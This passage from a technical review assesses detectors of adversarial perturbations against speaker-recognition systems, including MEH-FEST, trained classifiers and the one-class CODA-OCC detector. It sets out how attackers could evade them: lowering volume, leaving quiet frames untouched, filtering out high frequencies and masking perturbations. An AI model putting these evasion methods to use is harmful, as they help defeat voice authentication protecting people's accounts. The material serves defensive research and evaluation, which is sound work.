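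MEH-FEST never uses the recogniser, but its accuracy seems to depend on how the attacker used the recogniser. An operator can move the detector to another recogniser without changing the threshold, but an attacker with white-box access may produce perturbations that don't fit the detector's assumption. Pu and colleagues leave fuller results and an analysis of the two recognisers to future work, so the sizes of these differences are provisional.

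### Quieter perturbations

An attacker who knows about MEH-FEST can try to evade it by making the perturbation quieter, but this also weakens the attack. The white-noise formula requires a standard deviation below 0.00027, about a seventh of the 0.002 bound. When Zesheng Chen tested quieter attacks, the detector missed up to 93.16% of them, but only 42.06% fooled the recogniser, so at most that share could get past both. The original FakeBob attack succeeds almost every time against an undefended system.

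A second defence counters some of the remaining attacks by adding random noise to every recording before the recogniser scores it. This cut the success rate of the quieter attacks from 42.06% to 7.35%, while the recogniser's EER rose only from 6.20% to 6.63%. The noise has to be added after MEH-FEST has examined the recording, because the noise would raise E.

Chang and colleagues had already tested this defence against ordinary FakeBob attacks. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 reduced the attack's average success rate from 100% to 5.2% against a GMM recogniser and from 100% to 1.0% against an i-vector recogniser. The attack on the GMM recogniser also needed about 605 rounds instead of 23, because the noise made the scores that guide the attack unreliable. These averages come from 20 attacks on each of two users for the GMM recogniser and on one user for the i-vector recogniser.

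White-box attacks may be able to fool newer recognisers with much quieter perturbations. In the vocoder study, the smallest perturbation bound was apparently 5 in 16-bit audio units, or about 0.00015 on the scale from −1 to 1. A perturbation within that bound has a standard deviation of at most 0.00015, so if it resembles white noise, MEH-FEST should miss it at the published threshold. Perturbations that faint reversed most of the recogniser's decisions in the study, and the vocoder detector caught most of these perturbations.

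Lowering the volume of an adversarial recording could also hide it from the detector, because multiplying every sample by a constant a multiplies E by a². Playing the example's adversarial frame at a sixth of its amplitude would bring its energy just above the threshold, and a slightly lower volume would bring it below. Many recognisers are fairly insensitive to volume, so the attack might still work. The operator can prevent this by bringing all recordings, including the trusted ones, to the same level before measuring E.

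### Leaving the quiet frames alone

Taking the minimum makes the detector insensitive to loud consonants, but one clean frame can then hide a perturbation in all the others. If an attacker leaves the quietest frames untouched and perturbs the rest, E stays close to its value for the original recording.

Zesheng Chen found that the detector missed more attacks as the attacker left more quiet frames untouched, and at the preset threshold it eventually missed all of them. Choosing a new threshold for these attacks helped, but in the hardest case the detector still missed about a third of them and wrongly flagged about a third of genuine audio, too much for a usable service. Choosing the new threshold also requires examples of the attack, so the detector loses the advantage of needing only genuine audio.

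Overlapping frames may explain why some detection remained after retuning. If the detector's frames don't line up with the stretch that the attacker left alone, each one may include part of the perturbation. The attacker can avoid this by leaving a longer stretch untouched. Avoiding pauses probably weakens the attack only slightly, since recognisers often discard pauses before computing an embedding.

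An attacker who makes the perturbation quieter to evade MEH-FEST must accept a weaker attack, at least on the recognisers in the study. Leaving frames in the pauses untouched removes the evidence that MEH-FEST measures, but does not necessarily reduce the perturbation during speech, where the recogniser gets most of its information. Adding noise before scoring may still disrupt such an attack, but the noise would then provide the protection instead of the detector.

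### Background noise and missing frequencies

Ordinary recording conditions can raise or lower E. Broadband background noise raises it, which causes false alarms. If speech has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05, white noise about 45 dB weaker than the speech is enough to reach the detection limit of 0.00027. Real background noise is usually weaker above 7 kHz than at low frequencies, so it can be louder than this before the detector flags it. But a fan, running water or a cheap microphone can easily add enough high-frequency noise to cause a false alarm.

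The operator can include noisy recordings in the trusted set, which raises the threshold D. However, the smallest detectable σ grows with the square root of D. Raising D 54-fold would raise this detection limit to 0.002, and the detector would then miss FakeBob perturbations at their usual bound, even though FakeBob is the attack it otherwise detects best.

Nielsen and Tan measured how background noise affects detection in speech recognition. The table gives AUCs against white-box attacks for the network that used the high-frequency summary. They trained a separate network for each type and level of noise. Without noise, the AUC was 0.98.

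| Background noise | Speech 20 dB louder | Speech 10 dB louder | Equally loud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| City square | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Many people talking | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Cafeteria | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Kitchen | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Kitchen noise impaired detection the most. Nielsen and Tan found that its spectrum is much flatter than those of the other noises, so more of its energy falls in the high frequencies that the networks use to detect attacks. These networks were trained on examples with the same kind of noise and could use the whole spectrum, so a fixed threshold on a single energy value would probably perform worse.

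Removing high frequencies has the opposite effect. Traditional telephone calls carry roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz, and the common wideband mobile codec AMR-WB stops at about 7 kHz. After conversion to 16,000 samples a second, such audio has almost no energy in the band that MEH-FEST measures, so E is close to zero with or without a perturbation and the detector misses every attack. Banks that authenticate customers by telephone therefore cannot use the published version. A version for calls would have to use a lower band, where speech and background noise are stronger, and its accuracy there would need testing.

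Resampling can cause the same problem even for a file sent over the internet. Converting audio to 8,000 samples a second removes all frequencies above 4 kHz, and converting it back doesn't restore them. Lossy compression such as MP3 often discards the highest frequencies too, especially at low bit rates, depending on the encoder and its settings. Some codecs also add noise.

An attacker could use any of these steps deliberately. A filter that removes everything above 7 kHz hides the perturbation from MEH-FEST, and the attacker only has to ensure that what remains still fools the recogniser. Wang and colleagues, in their work on FraudWhistler, found that an adaptive attacker could make perturbations survive resampling and filtering. They did not use a 7 kHz limit, but recognisers generally give little weight to the highest frequencies, so removing them should not weaken the attack much.

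A loudspeaker playing the attack may reproduce frequencies above 7 kHz poorly, and the room and microphone add noise to both genuine and adversarial speech. Zesheng Chen left over-the-air tests for future work.

### An attack confined to loud parts of the spectrum

The white-noise assumption fits FakeBob, but other attacks can be designed differently. Park and Kim (2026), in *An Effective Energy Mask-Based Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Misclassification in Speaker Recognition*, restrict the perturbation to the loud parts of the spectrogram. They aim to protect privacy by making recordings of people's voices hard to match, and to keep the change inaudible. They did not design the method to evade MEH-FEST.

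It computes the energy of every cell in the spectrogram, where a cell is one frequency in one frame. The reference level is the highest energy left after excluding the strongest 5% of cells. A mask then allows changes only in cells within 20 dB of that level:

- μ(m, k) = 1 if the cell has at least a hundredth of the reference energy.
- μ(m, k) = 0 otherwise.

The attack calculates how to change the spectrogram, multiplies the change by the mask, and converts the result back into audio. An iterative version repeats the calculation 20 times. Cells above 7 kHz in a pause would almost always fall below the limit, so the perturbation would not change them. Some energy could spread from neighbouring frames when the attack rebuilds the waveform, but a pause longer than a few frames should contain some frames that stay almost unchanged. One such frame is enough for MEH-FEST to accept the recording.

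In Park and Kim's white-box tests, the attack worked about as well when it avoided the quiet cells. On ECAPA-TDNN, the iterative masked attack raised the recogniser's EER from 6.38% to 42.37%, compared with 42.36% for a similar attack without the mask. On a small ResNet34 recogniser, the EER rose from 0.25% on unaltered speech to 44.04% with the mask and 42.12% without it. The masked perturbation was also fainter. On ECAPA-TDNN, it was 38.1 dB below the speech, compared with 33.8 dB for the unmasked one.

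The paper's conclusion describes the method as targeting low-energy regions, but the equations and the description of the method both keep the perturbation in high-energy cells. If the conclusion were right, the perturbation would fall exactly where MEH-FEST measures energy.

Park and Kim didn't test any detectors, and nobody appears to have published a test of MEH-FEST against their attack. The definition of E gives strong reason to expect MEH-FEST to miss most of the attack's recordings at the preset threshold. A test would still be useful, because the conversion back to audio might leave more noise in the pauses than expected from the mask. Park and Kim also tested the masked attack only for avoiding recognition, not for impersonating a chosen person.

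## Classifiers trained on genuine and adversarial audio

MEH-FEST does poorly on perturbations that don't resemble white noise because Zesheng Chen decided in advance which trace of an attack to measure. Developers of a trained classifier don't have to make that decision. They collect and label genuine and adversarial recordings, then train a neural network to learn what distinguishes them.

The classifier converts a recording into spectral features, much as a recogniser does. The network then computes two numbers, z_a for "adversarial" and z_g for "genuine", and a softmax function turns them into a probability of attack:

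p = exp(z_a) / (exp(z_a) + exp(z_g))

Training pushes p towards 1 for adversarial examples and towards 0 for genuine ones. The detector flags a recording when p exceeds the detection threshold.

This probability depends on the proportion of adversarial examples in training. Suppose half of the training examples were adversarial, but only one recording in a thousand is adversarial in use. Even if p is perfectly calibrated for the training mix, p = 0.9 then corresponds to odds of 9 × 1/999 that the recording is adversarial, a probability of less than 1%. Operators should therefore treat p as a suspicion score, not a literal probability.

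No recogniser runs at test time, but the developer needs at least one to make the training attacks. Each training perturbation has the form

δ = A(x, g, ε)

where A is the attack algorithm, x the original recording, g the surrogate recogniser and ε the size limit. In BIM and PGD, every step follows the gradient of g's score, which gives the direction in which that score changes fastest. Another recogniser has different gradients and so produces a different δ. A classifier may therefore fail on an algorithm, a surrogate or a perturbation size that its training data lacked.

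### Changing the size, the algorithm and the recogniser

*Investigating Robustness of Adversarial Samples Detection for Automatic Speaker Verification* (Xu Li and colleagues, 2020) varied these three factors one at a time. Its classifier uses mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), here 24 numbers that summarise the shape of the spectrum every 10 milliseconds. The network is modelled on VGG, an image-recognition design built from small filters. Four convolutional layers detect local patterns in the features, a pooling layer takes the mean and deviation of the results over the whole recording, and dense layers compute the two outputs.

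For each attack setting, Li and colleagues used about 4,500 genuine recordings from VoxCeleb1 and about 4,500 adversarial ones. They trained the classifier on 30 speakers and tested it on 10 others. The surrogates were an i-vector system, an x-vector system and a ResNet-34 network. The attacks were BIM, which changes every feature value slightly, and the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which at each step changes only the value with the most influence on the score. JSMA ran for 300 steps, so it could alter at most 300 of the roughly 9,600 values in a four-second recording.

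When the test attacks matched the training attacks, accuracy was between 99.44% and 100%. The classifier also seems to detect attacks that fail to change the speaker recognition system's decision. The weakest BIM attack raised the x-vector system's EER from 5.97% to only 39.87%, so many of the altered recordings probably didn't change that system's decision. The classifier still labeled 99.83% of the test set correctly.

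These accuracies probably overstate how well the classifier would work on real recordings. The attacks changed the MFCCs directly, and the classifier received the altered MFCCs. A real attacker has to submit audio, and a waveform perturbation may look different once the detector converts it into features.

The next table gives accuracy when the perturbation size differed between training and testing. The surrogate was the x-vector system. The sizes are in feature units, so they aren't comparable with sizes given elsewhere in 16-bit audio units.

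| Attack and size in the test | Trained on the smallest size | Trained on the middle size | Trained on the largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, 0.3 | 99.83% | 48.65% | 48.61% |
| BIM, 1.0 | 99.82% | 100% | 87.01% |
| BIM, 2.0 | 99.83% | 100% | 100% |
| JSMA, 1.0 | 99.44% | 59.84% | 48.61% |
| JSMA, 3.0 | 99.83% | 100% | 98.41% |
| JSMA, 5.0 | 99.83% | 100% | 100% |

A classifier trained on faint perturbations also detected strong ones, but one trained on strong perturbations could not detect the faintest. Developers can address this by including very faint attacks in the training data.

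The classifier had more difficulty with attack algorithms that were missing from its training data. When trained on BIM and tested on JSMA, it had an EER of 50.55%, no better than guessing. Training on JSMA and testing on BIM gave an EER of 10.15%. Training on both attacks lowered the EERs to 0.46% for BIM and 0.92% for JSMA, so the network can learn both patterns if it receives examples of both. This approach doesn't help with algorithms that haven't been published yet.

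The third test changed the surrogate, with BIM as the attack throughout:

| Surrogate for the test attacks | Trained on i-vector attacks | Trained on x-vector attacks | Trained on ResNet attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-vector | 99.87% | 99.78% | 99.44% |
| X-vector | 99.65% | 99.83% | 99.39% |
| ResNet | 72.45% | 76.38% | 99.70% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the detector is robust to unseen recognisers because its worst EER was only 6.27%. But at accuracies of 72.45% and 76.38%, it missed many attacks. An accuracy of 48.61% appears twice in the table of sizes and again when the classifier trained on BIM was tested on JSMA. This is apparently the share of genuine recordings in the test set, and so the score of a classifier that labels everything genuine. If the detector made almost no errors on genuine audio, judging by its other results, then it caught only about 46% of the ResNet attacks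 at 72.45% accuracy, and about 54% at 76.38%, after training on x-vector attacks.

An operator could lower the detection threshold using genuine audio alone. The classifier trained on i-vector attacks would then catch about 94% of the ResNet attacks, at a false alarm rate of 6.27%. That is roughly twenty times the false alarm rate at its original threshold, which was at most about 0.3%. At the original threshold, however, the classifier lost half its detections when moved to the unseen recogniser.

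Transfer between the i-vector and x-vector systems was almost perfect, although one is a statistical model and the other a neural network. Li and colleagues suggest that the scoring method matters more than the embedding, since both systems use probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA) for scoring, while the ResNet system uses cosine similarity. The results in the table fit this explanation, but with only three recognisers, the effect of the scoring method can't be separated from that of the ResNet system's other differences.

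### Learning the type of attack

In *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks*, Villalba, Joshi and colleagues (2021) trained a network to identify which attack was used, which a classifier with only two labels is not trained to do. The network uses a speaker recogniser's architecture, but it produces a ten-number embedding of the attack rather than the voice.

The network had nine labels, one for genuine audio and eight for attacks. The attacks came from FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner method, with different norms used to measure perturbation size. L∞ is the largest change to any sample, L2 is the square root of the summed squared changes, L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and L0 is the number of samples changed. All the attacks were white-box and targeted one ResNet recogniser, and the researchers kept only those that succeeded.

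The network assigned the correct label 90.2% of the time. Many of its mistakes were confusions between similar attacks, such as the L1 and L2 versions of PGD, which don't matter if the operator only wants to know whether a recording is adversarial. As a detector of adversarial audio, it flagged 1.2% of genuine recordings and missed 0.9% to 2.8% of adversarial ones, depending on the attack. In a second test, with speech from a different collection and attacks on speaker verification, it flagged 5.9% of genuine recordings and missed 1.4% to 4.5% of adversarial ones, again depending on the attack.

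Villalba and colleagues then left all Carlini-Wagner attacks out of training. They compared the embeddings of pairs of recordings to decide whether both recordings contained the same type of attack. The EER was 12.6% for attacks seen in training and 41.5% for Carlini-Wagner attacks.

They also tried to recognise when an attack was unfamiliar. The EER was 37.3% when the test included genuine recordings, which count as familiar, and about 19% when every recording was adversarial. The network therefore often placed unfamiliar attacks close to genuine speech, where they are hardest to detect. The 19% in the abstract applies only if another method has already established that the recordings are adversarial.

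The speech itself makes the task harder, because it is much louder than the perturbation and carries no information about the attack. Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), in *AdvEst*, therefore trained a denoiser to estimate the clean recording x̂ and gave the classifier only the remainder:

δ̂ = x′ − x̂

where x′ is the received recording. This raised accuracy on known attacks from 92.23% to 96.30%. For recognising Carlini-Wagner attacks as new, it lowered the EER from 21.36% to 9.06% without genuine audio, but only from 42.86% to 37.99% with it. Estimating the perturbation helped to tell attacks apart, and did much less to separate an unfamiliar attack from genuine speech.

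The denoiser also has to learn from examples of attacks. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) tested how well defenders could restore the original speech, given different amounts of knowledge about the method that generated the perturbation. Well-informed defenders removed the perturbation almost completely, while those with no knowledge of the method only reduced its effect on the extracted voice characteristics. An AdvEst denoiser facing an unfamiliar attack is in a similar position to the uninformed defenders, so its estimate δ̂ may be poor when an accurate one would help the classifier most.

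### The small drop on unknown attacks

*Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, the 2024 paper from the same group, returned to classifying audio as genuine or adversarial. Joshi and colleagues used the AdvEst denoiser followed by a small ResNet classifier. On eight attacks against one recogniser, the detector reached an AUC of 0.982 and an EER of 6.34%. A separate classifier, without the denoiser, identified the type of attack with 86.48% accuracy when genuine audio was excluded.

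Joshi and colleagues then built a second dataset, with four attacks on each of four recognisers. The AUC fell to 0.961 and the EER rose to 8.89%. They attribute this to having less data and fewer types of attack. The greater variety of recognisers could also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

To test unknown attacks, they retrained the detector four times, each time without one of the attacks:

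| Attack left out of training | AUC on that attack | EER on that attack | AUC on all four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.961 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.916 | 14.68% | 0.953 |
| FGSM | 0.983 | 4.46% | 0.968 |
| PGD, L2 | 0.956 | 9.50% | 0.955 |
| PGD, L∞ | 0.980 | 5.12% | 0.967 |

The paper's abstract reports that AUC drops by no more than 0.03 for unknown attacks. That matches the difference between 0.982, from the first dataset, and 0.953, the lowest value in the last column. But the last column mixes the unknown attack, Carlini-Wagner, with three familiar ones. On Carlini-Wagner alone, the AUC was 0.916, which is 0.066 below 0.982. Unfamiliarity may not explain all of this gap, since Carlini-Wagner perturbations are very small and may be hard to detect even after training on them.

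The detector performed slightly better overall when its training data left out FGSM or PGD with the L∞ norm than when it included every attack. Extra examples should not normally reduce performance, so differences of about 0.007 are probably chance variation between training runs.

The good results on FGSM and PGD are also less surprising because FGSM is a one-step version of PGD, so when either was left out of the training data, the other was still in it. The denoiser had probably been trained on both attacks too, since the AdvEst study trained one denoiser on every attack and another on every attack except Carlini-Wagner. Only the Carlini-Wagner attack could have been new to the whole detector, and it had the highest EER.

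This explains much of the apparent conflict with the 2020 results. JSMA changes a few values a lot and BIM changes all of them a little, so training a classifier on one does not prepare it for the other. *LMD* describes the performance of trained classifiers as dropping "dramatically in unseen attacks", which is true of BIM and JSMA but too strong for attacks from the same family. None of these tests involved an adaptive attacker. Joshi and colleagues leave that to future work, although Carlini and Wagner had already evaded a similar classifier for images every time.

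### What the perturbation reveals about the surrogate

Joshi and colleagues used the second dataset for the classifier that names the attacked recogniser. The four classes were almost balanced, and always naming the most common one would have been right 26.9% of the time, so the accuracy of 72.28% is well above chance. Each row below shows how the classifier labelled attacks on one recogniser:

| Recogniser attacked | Labelled light ResNet34 | Labelled ResNet34 | Labelled ResNet with frequency weighting | Labelled ECAPA-TDNN |
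|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light ResNet34 | 81.1% | 12.2% | 5.3% | 1.5% |
| ResNet34 | 24.5% | 54.7% | 19.3% | 1.5% |
| ResNet with frequency weighting | 13.7% | 23.9% | 59.5% | 2.9% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 4.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 92.0% |

In most errors, the classifier confused one ResNet with another. These figures imply an accuracy of about 96.5% if the classifier only had to distinguish ECAPA-TDNN from the ResNet family. The perturbation carries a strong trace of the surrogate's general architecture and a weaker trace of the specific network.

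A detector that never queries a recogniser could still come to depend on these traces. If all its adversarial training examples were computed on ResNets, it might learn what ResNet perturbations look like and miss those computed on ECAPA-TDNN.

The 72.28% shows that this dependence is possible, but not that it occurs. Perturbations from different surrogates can differ but still share features that genuine speech lacks, and a detector could rely on those shared features. The 2020 study found both outcomes. Its classifier transferred almost perfectly between i-vector and x-vector attacks, but missed about half of the ResNet attacks when trained on either of the other two types.

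Research on images suggests that attacks using a model's gradients leave clearer traces of that model than attacks that don't. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, computed attacks on 135 image classifiers that differed in architecture, filter size, activation function and the share of weights set to zero. In one experiment they fixed the architecture and trained a network to infer the other three properties, each with three possible values, so guessing would give about 33%. For a standard PGD attack, which uses gradients, accuracy was 95.07% from the exact perturbation, 83.20% from an estimated one and 66.62% from the altered image. For Square, a random-search attack that doesn't use gradients, accuracy was only about 44% even from the exact perturbation.

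The trace therefore seems to come largely from the gradients. Yao and colleagues also found that attacks which transfer easily between models are hard to attribute to their source. If the same is true in speaker recognition, a detector would depend least on the recognisers used in its training when it faces the attacks that transfer best, which are the ones an outside attacker would want to use. That would favour trained classifiers, but nobody appears to have tested this on speech.

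### Tests on an unseen recogniser are rare

A detector's result on an unseen attack algorithm gives little information about how it would handle an unseen recogniser. The four studies mostly tested the former:

| Study | Attack algorithm missing from training | Recogniser missing from training |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | Yes, BIM or JSMA | Yes, with three speaker recognisers |
| Villalba and colleagues, 2021 | Yes, Carlini-Wagner | Only a speech recognition system |
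| AdvEst, 2022 | Yes, Carlini-Wagner | No |
| Joshi and colleagues, 2024 | Yes, each of four in turn | No |

When Villalba and colleagues tested their network on attacks against speech recognition, it identified the attack correctly only 5% of the time and labelled about half of the adversarial files genuine. The task, speech dataset and attack settings had all changed along with the attacked model, so the result can't show how much the change of model mattered.

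The detectors that showed small drops in the 2024 study had trained on attacks against all four recognisers in the test. These results support the claim that a classifier can handle a new attack from a familiar family, but not that it works on a new recogniser. The 2020 study remains the only direct test of that, and it used three older systems and attacks on features instead of audio.

More recent work has mostly tested detectors on synthetic and converted speech, some of it with adversarial processing added. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, evaluated detectors from 53 teams in a competition using such speech and found that adversarial attacks degraded performance. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024), which describes one entry, reports an EER of about 5% on the four attack types that include an adversarial method called Malacopula, higher than on other types. The later system in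 *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had an EER of 4.97% on one of those four types, but 7.74% on a type outside the group. Detectors in this competition can use signs of synthesis as well as the adversarial change, so their error rates don't apply to real speech with a small perturbation.

In their 2025 over-the-air study, Wang and colleagues argue that perturbations depend closely on the attacked model, and that even a change in its training data or loss function can alter them substantially. They trained on genuine speech alone because, they say, two-class detectors often overfit to known attacks. They did not test a two-class detector, so they have no comparison to support this choice. Their AdvSV 2.0 collection would make one possible, because it contains attacks computed separately on four recognisers. A researcher could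 train a classifier on attacks from three of them, test it on the fourth, and repeat this for each recogniser.

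## Detectors trained only on genuine speech, and a direct comparison with querying

One-class detectors learn from genuine speech alone, so they need no examples of attacks. FraudWhistler applies a one-class support vector machine to the recogniser's scores, while CODA-OCC, from the 2025 over-the-air study by Wang and colleagues, uses one-class detection on the audio.

Wang and colleagues also compared CODA-OCC with a vocoder detector that queries a recogniser. CODA-OCC had an EER of 11.2%, compared with 19.8% for the vocoder detector. They attribute the difference to the vocoder detector's reliance on one recogniser, but their experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

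### Fitting a sphere around genuine speech

CODA-OCC begins with wav2vec 2.0, a public network that learned to represent speech from large amounts of unlabelled audio. A second network turns those features into one vector φ(x) for each recording x. Training moves the vectors of genuine recordings towards a centre c and tries to enclose them in a small sphere of radius R. It minimises

R² + (1/n) Σᵢ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² − R²)

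where n is the number of genuine training recordings. The first term keeps the sphere small, and the second adds a penalty for every recording outside it. At test time, the detector computes the distance d(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖ and flags the recording if d(x) is greater than R.

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues developed this method in *Deep One-Class Classification* (2018) to find anomalies of any kind, and tested it on adversarial images of stop signs. Their formula divides the penalty by νn instead of n, where ν is a number up to 1 that the developer chooses. The choice of ν determines the radius. If R² grows slightly, the first term rises by the same amount, while the penalty falls by that amount times p/ν, where p is the share of training recordings outside the sphere. These changes cancel when p = ν, so ν = 0.05 leaves about 5% of the genuine recordings outside.

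The formula in the CODA-OCC paper has no ν, which is equivalent to setting ν = 1. The changes then balance only when the whole training set lies outside the sphere. The best radius is no larger than the distance to the nearest training recording, and the objective reduces to the average squared distance from the centre:

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖²

Training can still work, because Ruff and colleagues propose essentially this simpler objective for when most training data is normal. But using this R as the detector's threshold would flag almost all genuine speech. Wang and colleagues report taking their thresholds from validation data.

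The network can also collapse, giving every recording the same vector c, so that it can't tell recordings apart. The objective is then zero, its lowest possible value. Ruff and colleagues proved that this can happen if training can move the centre or if the network's layers include bias terms (constants added to a layer's output), so they fixed the centre before training. The CODA-OCC formula lists the centre among the quantities that training adjusts, and the paper doesn't explain what prevents collapse. The network evidently didn't collapse, because the detector's results are far better than chance. Wang and colleagues kept the version with the lowest EER on validation data, which would have ruled out a collapsed one.

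### A sphere for each layer and two aligned corpora

CODA-OCC makes two additions to this basic method. One uses the different layers of wav2vec 2.0. The early layers mostly capture acoustic detail, later ones capture speech sounds and then word meaning, and the last ones capture speech sounds and acoustics again. A small perturbation changes the acoustics but usually not the words, so it may show up in some layers but not others.

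CODA-OCC therefore fits a separate sphere to each layer. Training keeps a layer's features close to that layer's centre and to a common centre for genuine speech, while pushing the centres of different layers apart. The paper describes this objective in words and a diagram but gives no formula, so the relative weight of its parts is unclear. Pushing the centres apart should stop the network from giving all layers the same vector, although each layer's features could still collapse to that layer's centre.

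The other addition deals with differences between genuine recordings. Wang and colleagues trained on Libri-Light, a corpus of audiobooks read steadily with little noise. VoxCeleb2 comes from YouTube and contains background noise and sometimes several speakers, so a sphere fitted to audiobooks may exclude much of its speech.

CODA-OCC fits a sphere to each corpus and brings the two together. With S for Libri-Light and T for VoxCeleb2, the alignment method minimises

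J(S) + J(T) + ‖c_S − c_T‖² + MMD(S, T)

J is the sphere objective applied to one corpus, and the third term draws the two centres together. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how differently the features of the two corpora are distributed. Its usual squared form is

MMD² = mean k(s, s′) + mean k(t, t′) − 2 × mean k(s, t)

where s and s′ are features from Libri-Light, t and t′ are features from VoxCeleb2, and k is large when two features are similar. The result is zero if recordings from different corpora are, on average, as similar as recordings from the same corpus. Training therefore favours features that don't reveal whether the speech came from an audiobook or a video.

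Alignment requires only genuine speech from the second source, not attacks or a recogniser. But a network that learns to ignore noise and compression may also ignore adversarial perturbations that resemble them.

### The recordings in AdvSV 2.0

Wang and colleagues built AdvSV 2.0 from Libri-Light recordings of 5,669 speakers, using clips of about four seconds. They paired each speaker with a clip of somebody else and altered that clip so a recogniser would accept it as the speaker's. They did this with each of the four recognisers alone and with each group of three, which gave eight attacks per speaker, or 45,352 digital files.

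They then played these files through three loudspeakers, priced from about $50 to $300, and recorded them on three phones, priced from about $310 to $900. The loudspeaker and phone were 30 centimetres apart in a soundproof studio. They also played and recorded attacks computed with simulated playback, which brought the collection to 629,735 recordings, about 800 hours of audio. About 93% of the recordings had been played through a loudspeaker.

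The detection test used 547,264 of these recordings and 123,817 genuine ones, split almost equally between Libri-Light and VoxCeleb2. The querying baseline was Wu and colleagues' vocoder detector, which used scores from a ResNet recogniser.

| Detector | EER | Attacks missed | False alarms, all genuine speech | False alarms, Libri-Light | False alarms, VoxCeleb2 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
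| Vocoder baseline | 19.8% | 30.0% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 17.3% | 0.90 |
| Plain one-class | 37.4% | 38.1% | 36.8% | 8.0% | 65.7% | 0.67 |
| One-class with a sphere per layer | 18.1% | 18.2% | 18.1% | 2.9% | 33.2% | 0.88 |
| One-class with aligned corpora | 13.5% | 14.0% | 13.0% | 5.0% | 20.9% | 0.93 |
| CODA-OCC (both additions) | 11.2% | 11.2% | 11.3% | 2.6% | 19.9% | 0.95 |

The baseline's overall false alarm rate of 12.1% doesn't match its rates on the two genuine test sets, 5.2% and 17.3%. The sets are almost the same size, so the overall rate should be about 11.3%. With either figure, the baseline and CODA-OCC flagged a similar share of genuine speech, while CODA-OCC missed far fewer attacks.

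### False alarms on speech from another source

The plain one-class detector, which does not use the recogniser, did worse than the baseline on every measure in the table. It flagged 65.7% of genuine VoxCeleb2 recordings as adversarial, compared with 8.0% of genuine Libri-Light recordings. It had learned what the audiobooks in Libri-Light sound like, and much of the YouTube speech in VoxCeleb2 was too different.

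Adding VoxCeleb2 to the training data without alignment lowered the EER only a little, from 37.4% to 30.7%. Alignment lowered it to 13.5%. Aligning only the features gave 16.7%, and aligning only the spheres gave 18.9%. How the corpora were combined therefore mattered more than the additional speech itself.

The version with a sphere per layer was the better of the two trained without VoxCeleb2 speech, and it roughly matched the baseline. Its EER was slightly lower, but its AUC was slightly worse and it flagged 33.2% of VoxCeleb2 recordings, almost twice the baseline's rate. CODA-OCC's clear lead therefore depended on training on genuine speech from one of the test corpora.

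The comparison was at least partly fair to the baseline, because both detectors may have benefited from familiar recording conditions. Wang and colleagues trained their recognisers on VoxCeleb2, and Wu and colleagues had trained the original vocoder on VoxCeleb1, which also comes from YouTube. The experiment does not show how CODA-OCC would handle a source missing from its training, such as telephone calls.

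Even with alignment, CODA-OCC flagged 19.9% of genuine VoxCeleb2 recordings, and the baseline flagged 17.3%. With either detector, a service whose calls resembled these recordings would reject about one genuine caller in five. CODA-OCC needs no recogniser, but its performance depends heavily on recording conditions.

The vocoder detector's performance also depends on the input audio, since its false alarm rate more than tripled from Libri-Light to VoxCeleb2. Bai and colleagues (2026) warn that the detection threshold may vary with both the input audio and the recogniser. Noise probably affects how accurately the vocoder rebuilds a voice, and therefore how much the score changes for genuine speech.

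An operator could reduce false alarms by setting a looser threshold for noisy recordings, but this would let more attacks through. Wang and colleagues' experiment can't show how many, because every attack in AdvSV 2.0 started from an audiobook, which is clean, read speech. CODA-OCC's miss rate of 11.2% therefore doesn't cover attacks on noisy speech, where its false alarm rate was highest.

### Detecting the loudspeaker instead of the perturbation

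At least 91% of the attacks in the test had been played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded with a phone's microphone, while the genuine recordings had not. A one-class detector flags anything unusual, so it could have flagged these attacks because of the effects of playback rather than the perturbation.

An earlier study from the same group, *AdvSV* (2023), found this problem. Its detector rebuilt each recording with a vocoder, subtracted the result from the original to remove the voice and words, and gave the remainder to a one-class classifier. The table shows the detector's EERs for attacks computed on one recogniser and on three. The first row has only one figure because that test used genuine speech that had been played back, with no perturbation.

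| Recordings the detector should flag | Genuine speech used in training | One surrogate | Three surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine speech after playback | Without playback | 6.66% | – |
| Adversarial files without playback | Without playback | 66.73% | 69.83% |
| Adversarial speech after playback | Without playback | 3.49% | 3.20% |
| Adversarial speech after playback | After playback | 33.53% | 34.61% |

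The detector recognised playback well but did worse than guessing on perturbations in digital files. When its training speech had also gone through a loudspeaker, the EER on played-back attacks rose about tenfold. *AdvSV* concludes that perturbations are harder to detect than playback.

CODA-OCC uses different features and may be better at finding perturbations. However, the 2025 study didn't include a control in which unaltered speech was played back, and it doesn't separately report results for digital files that weren't played back. These files made up at most 8.3% of the attacks in the test, so CODA-OCC could have missed all of them and still had its overall miss rate of 11.2%.

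Detecting playback is useful for a smart speaker, because its legitimate users speak to it directly, but it does not protect a service that accepts audio files. Playback detection also makes the comparison with querying uneven, because a score-change detector compares a recording with a rebuilt copy. Both contain the effects of playback, so those effects alone should not help the detector much.

Recording length may have given CODA-OCC another shortcut. The attacks averaged 4.6 seconds, while the genuine test recordings averaged 19 seconds for Libri-Light and 7.7 seconds for VoxCeleb2. Unless the detector cut every recording to the same length, its features could have reflected this difference. Short clips may also have made the baseline's scores less stable. The paper doesn't mention any adjustment for length.

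### Why the baseline missed 30% of the attacks

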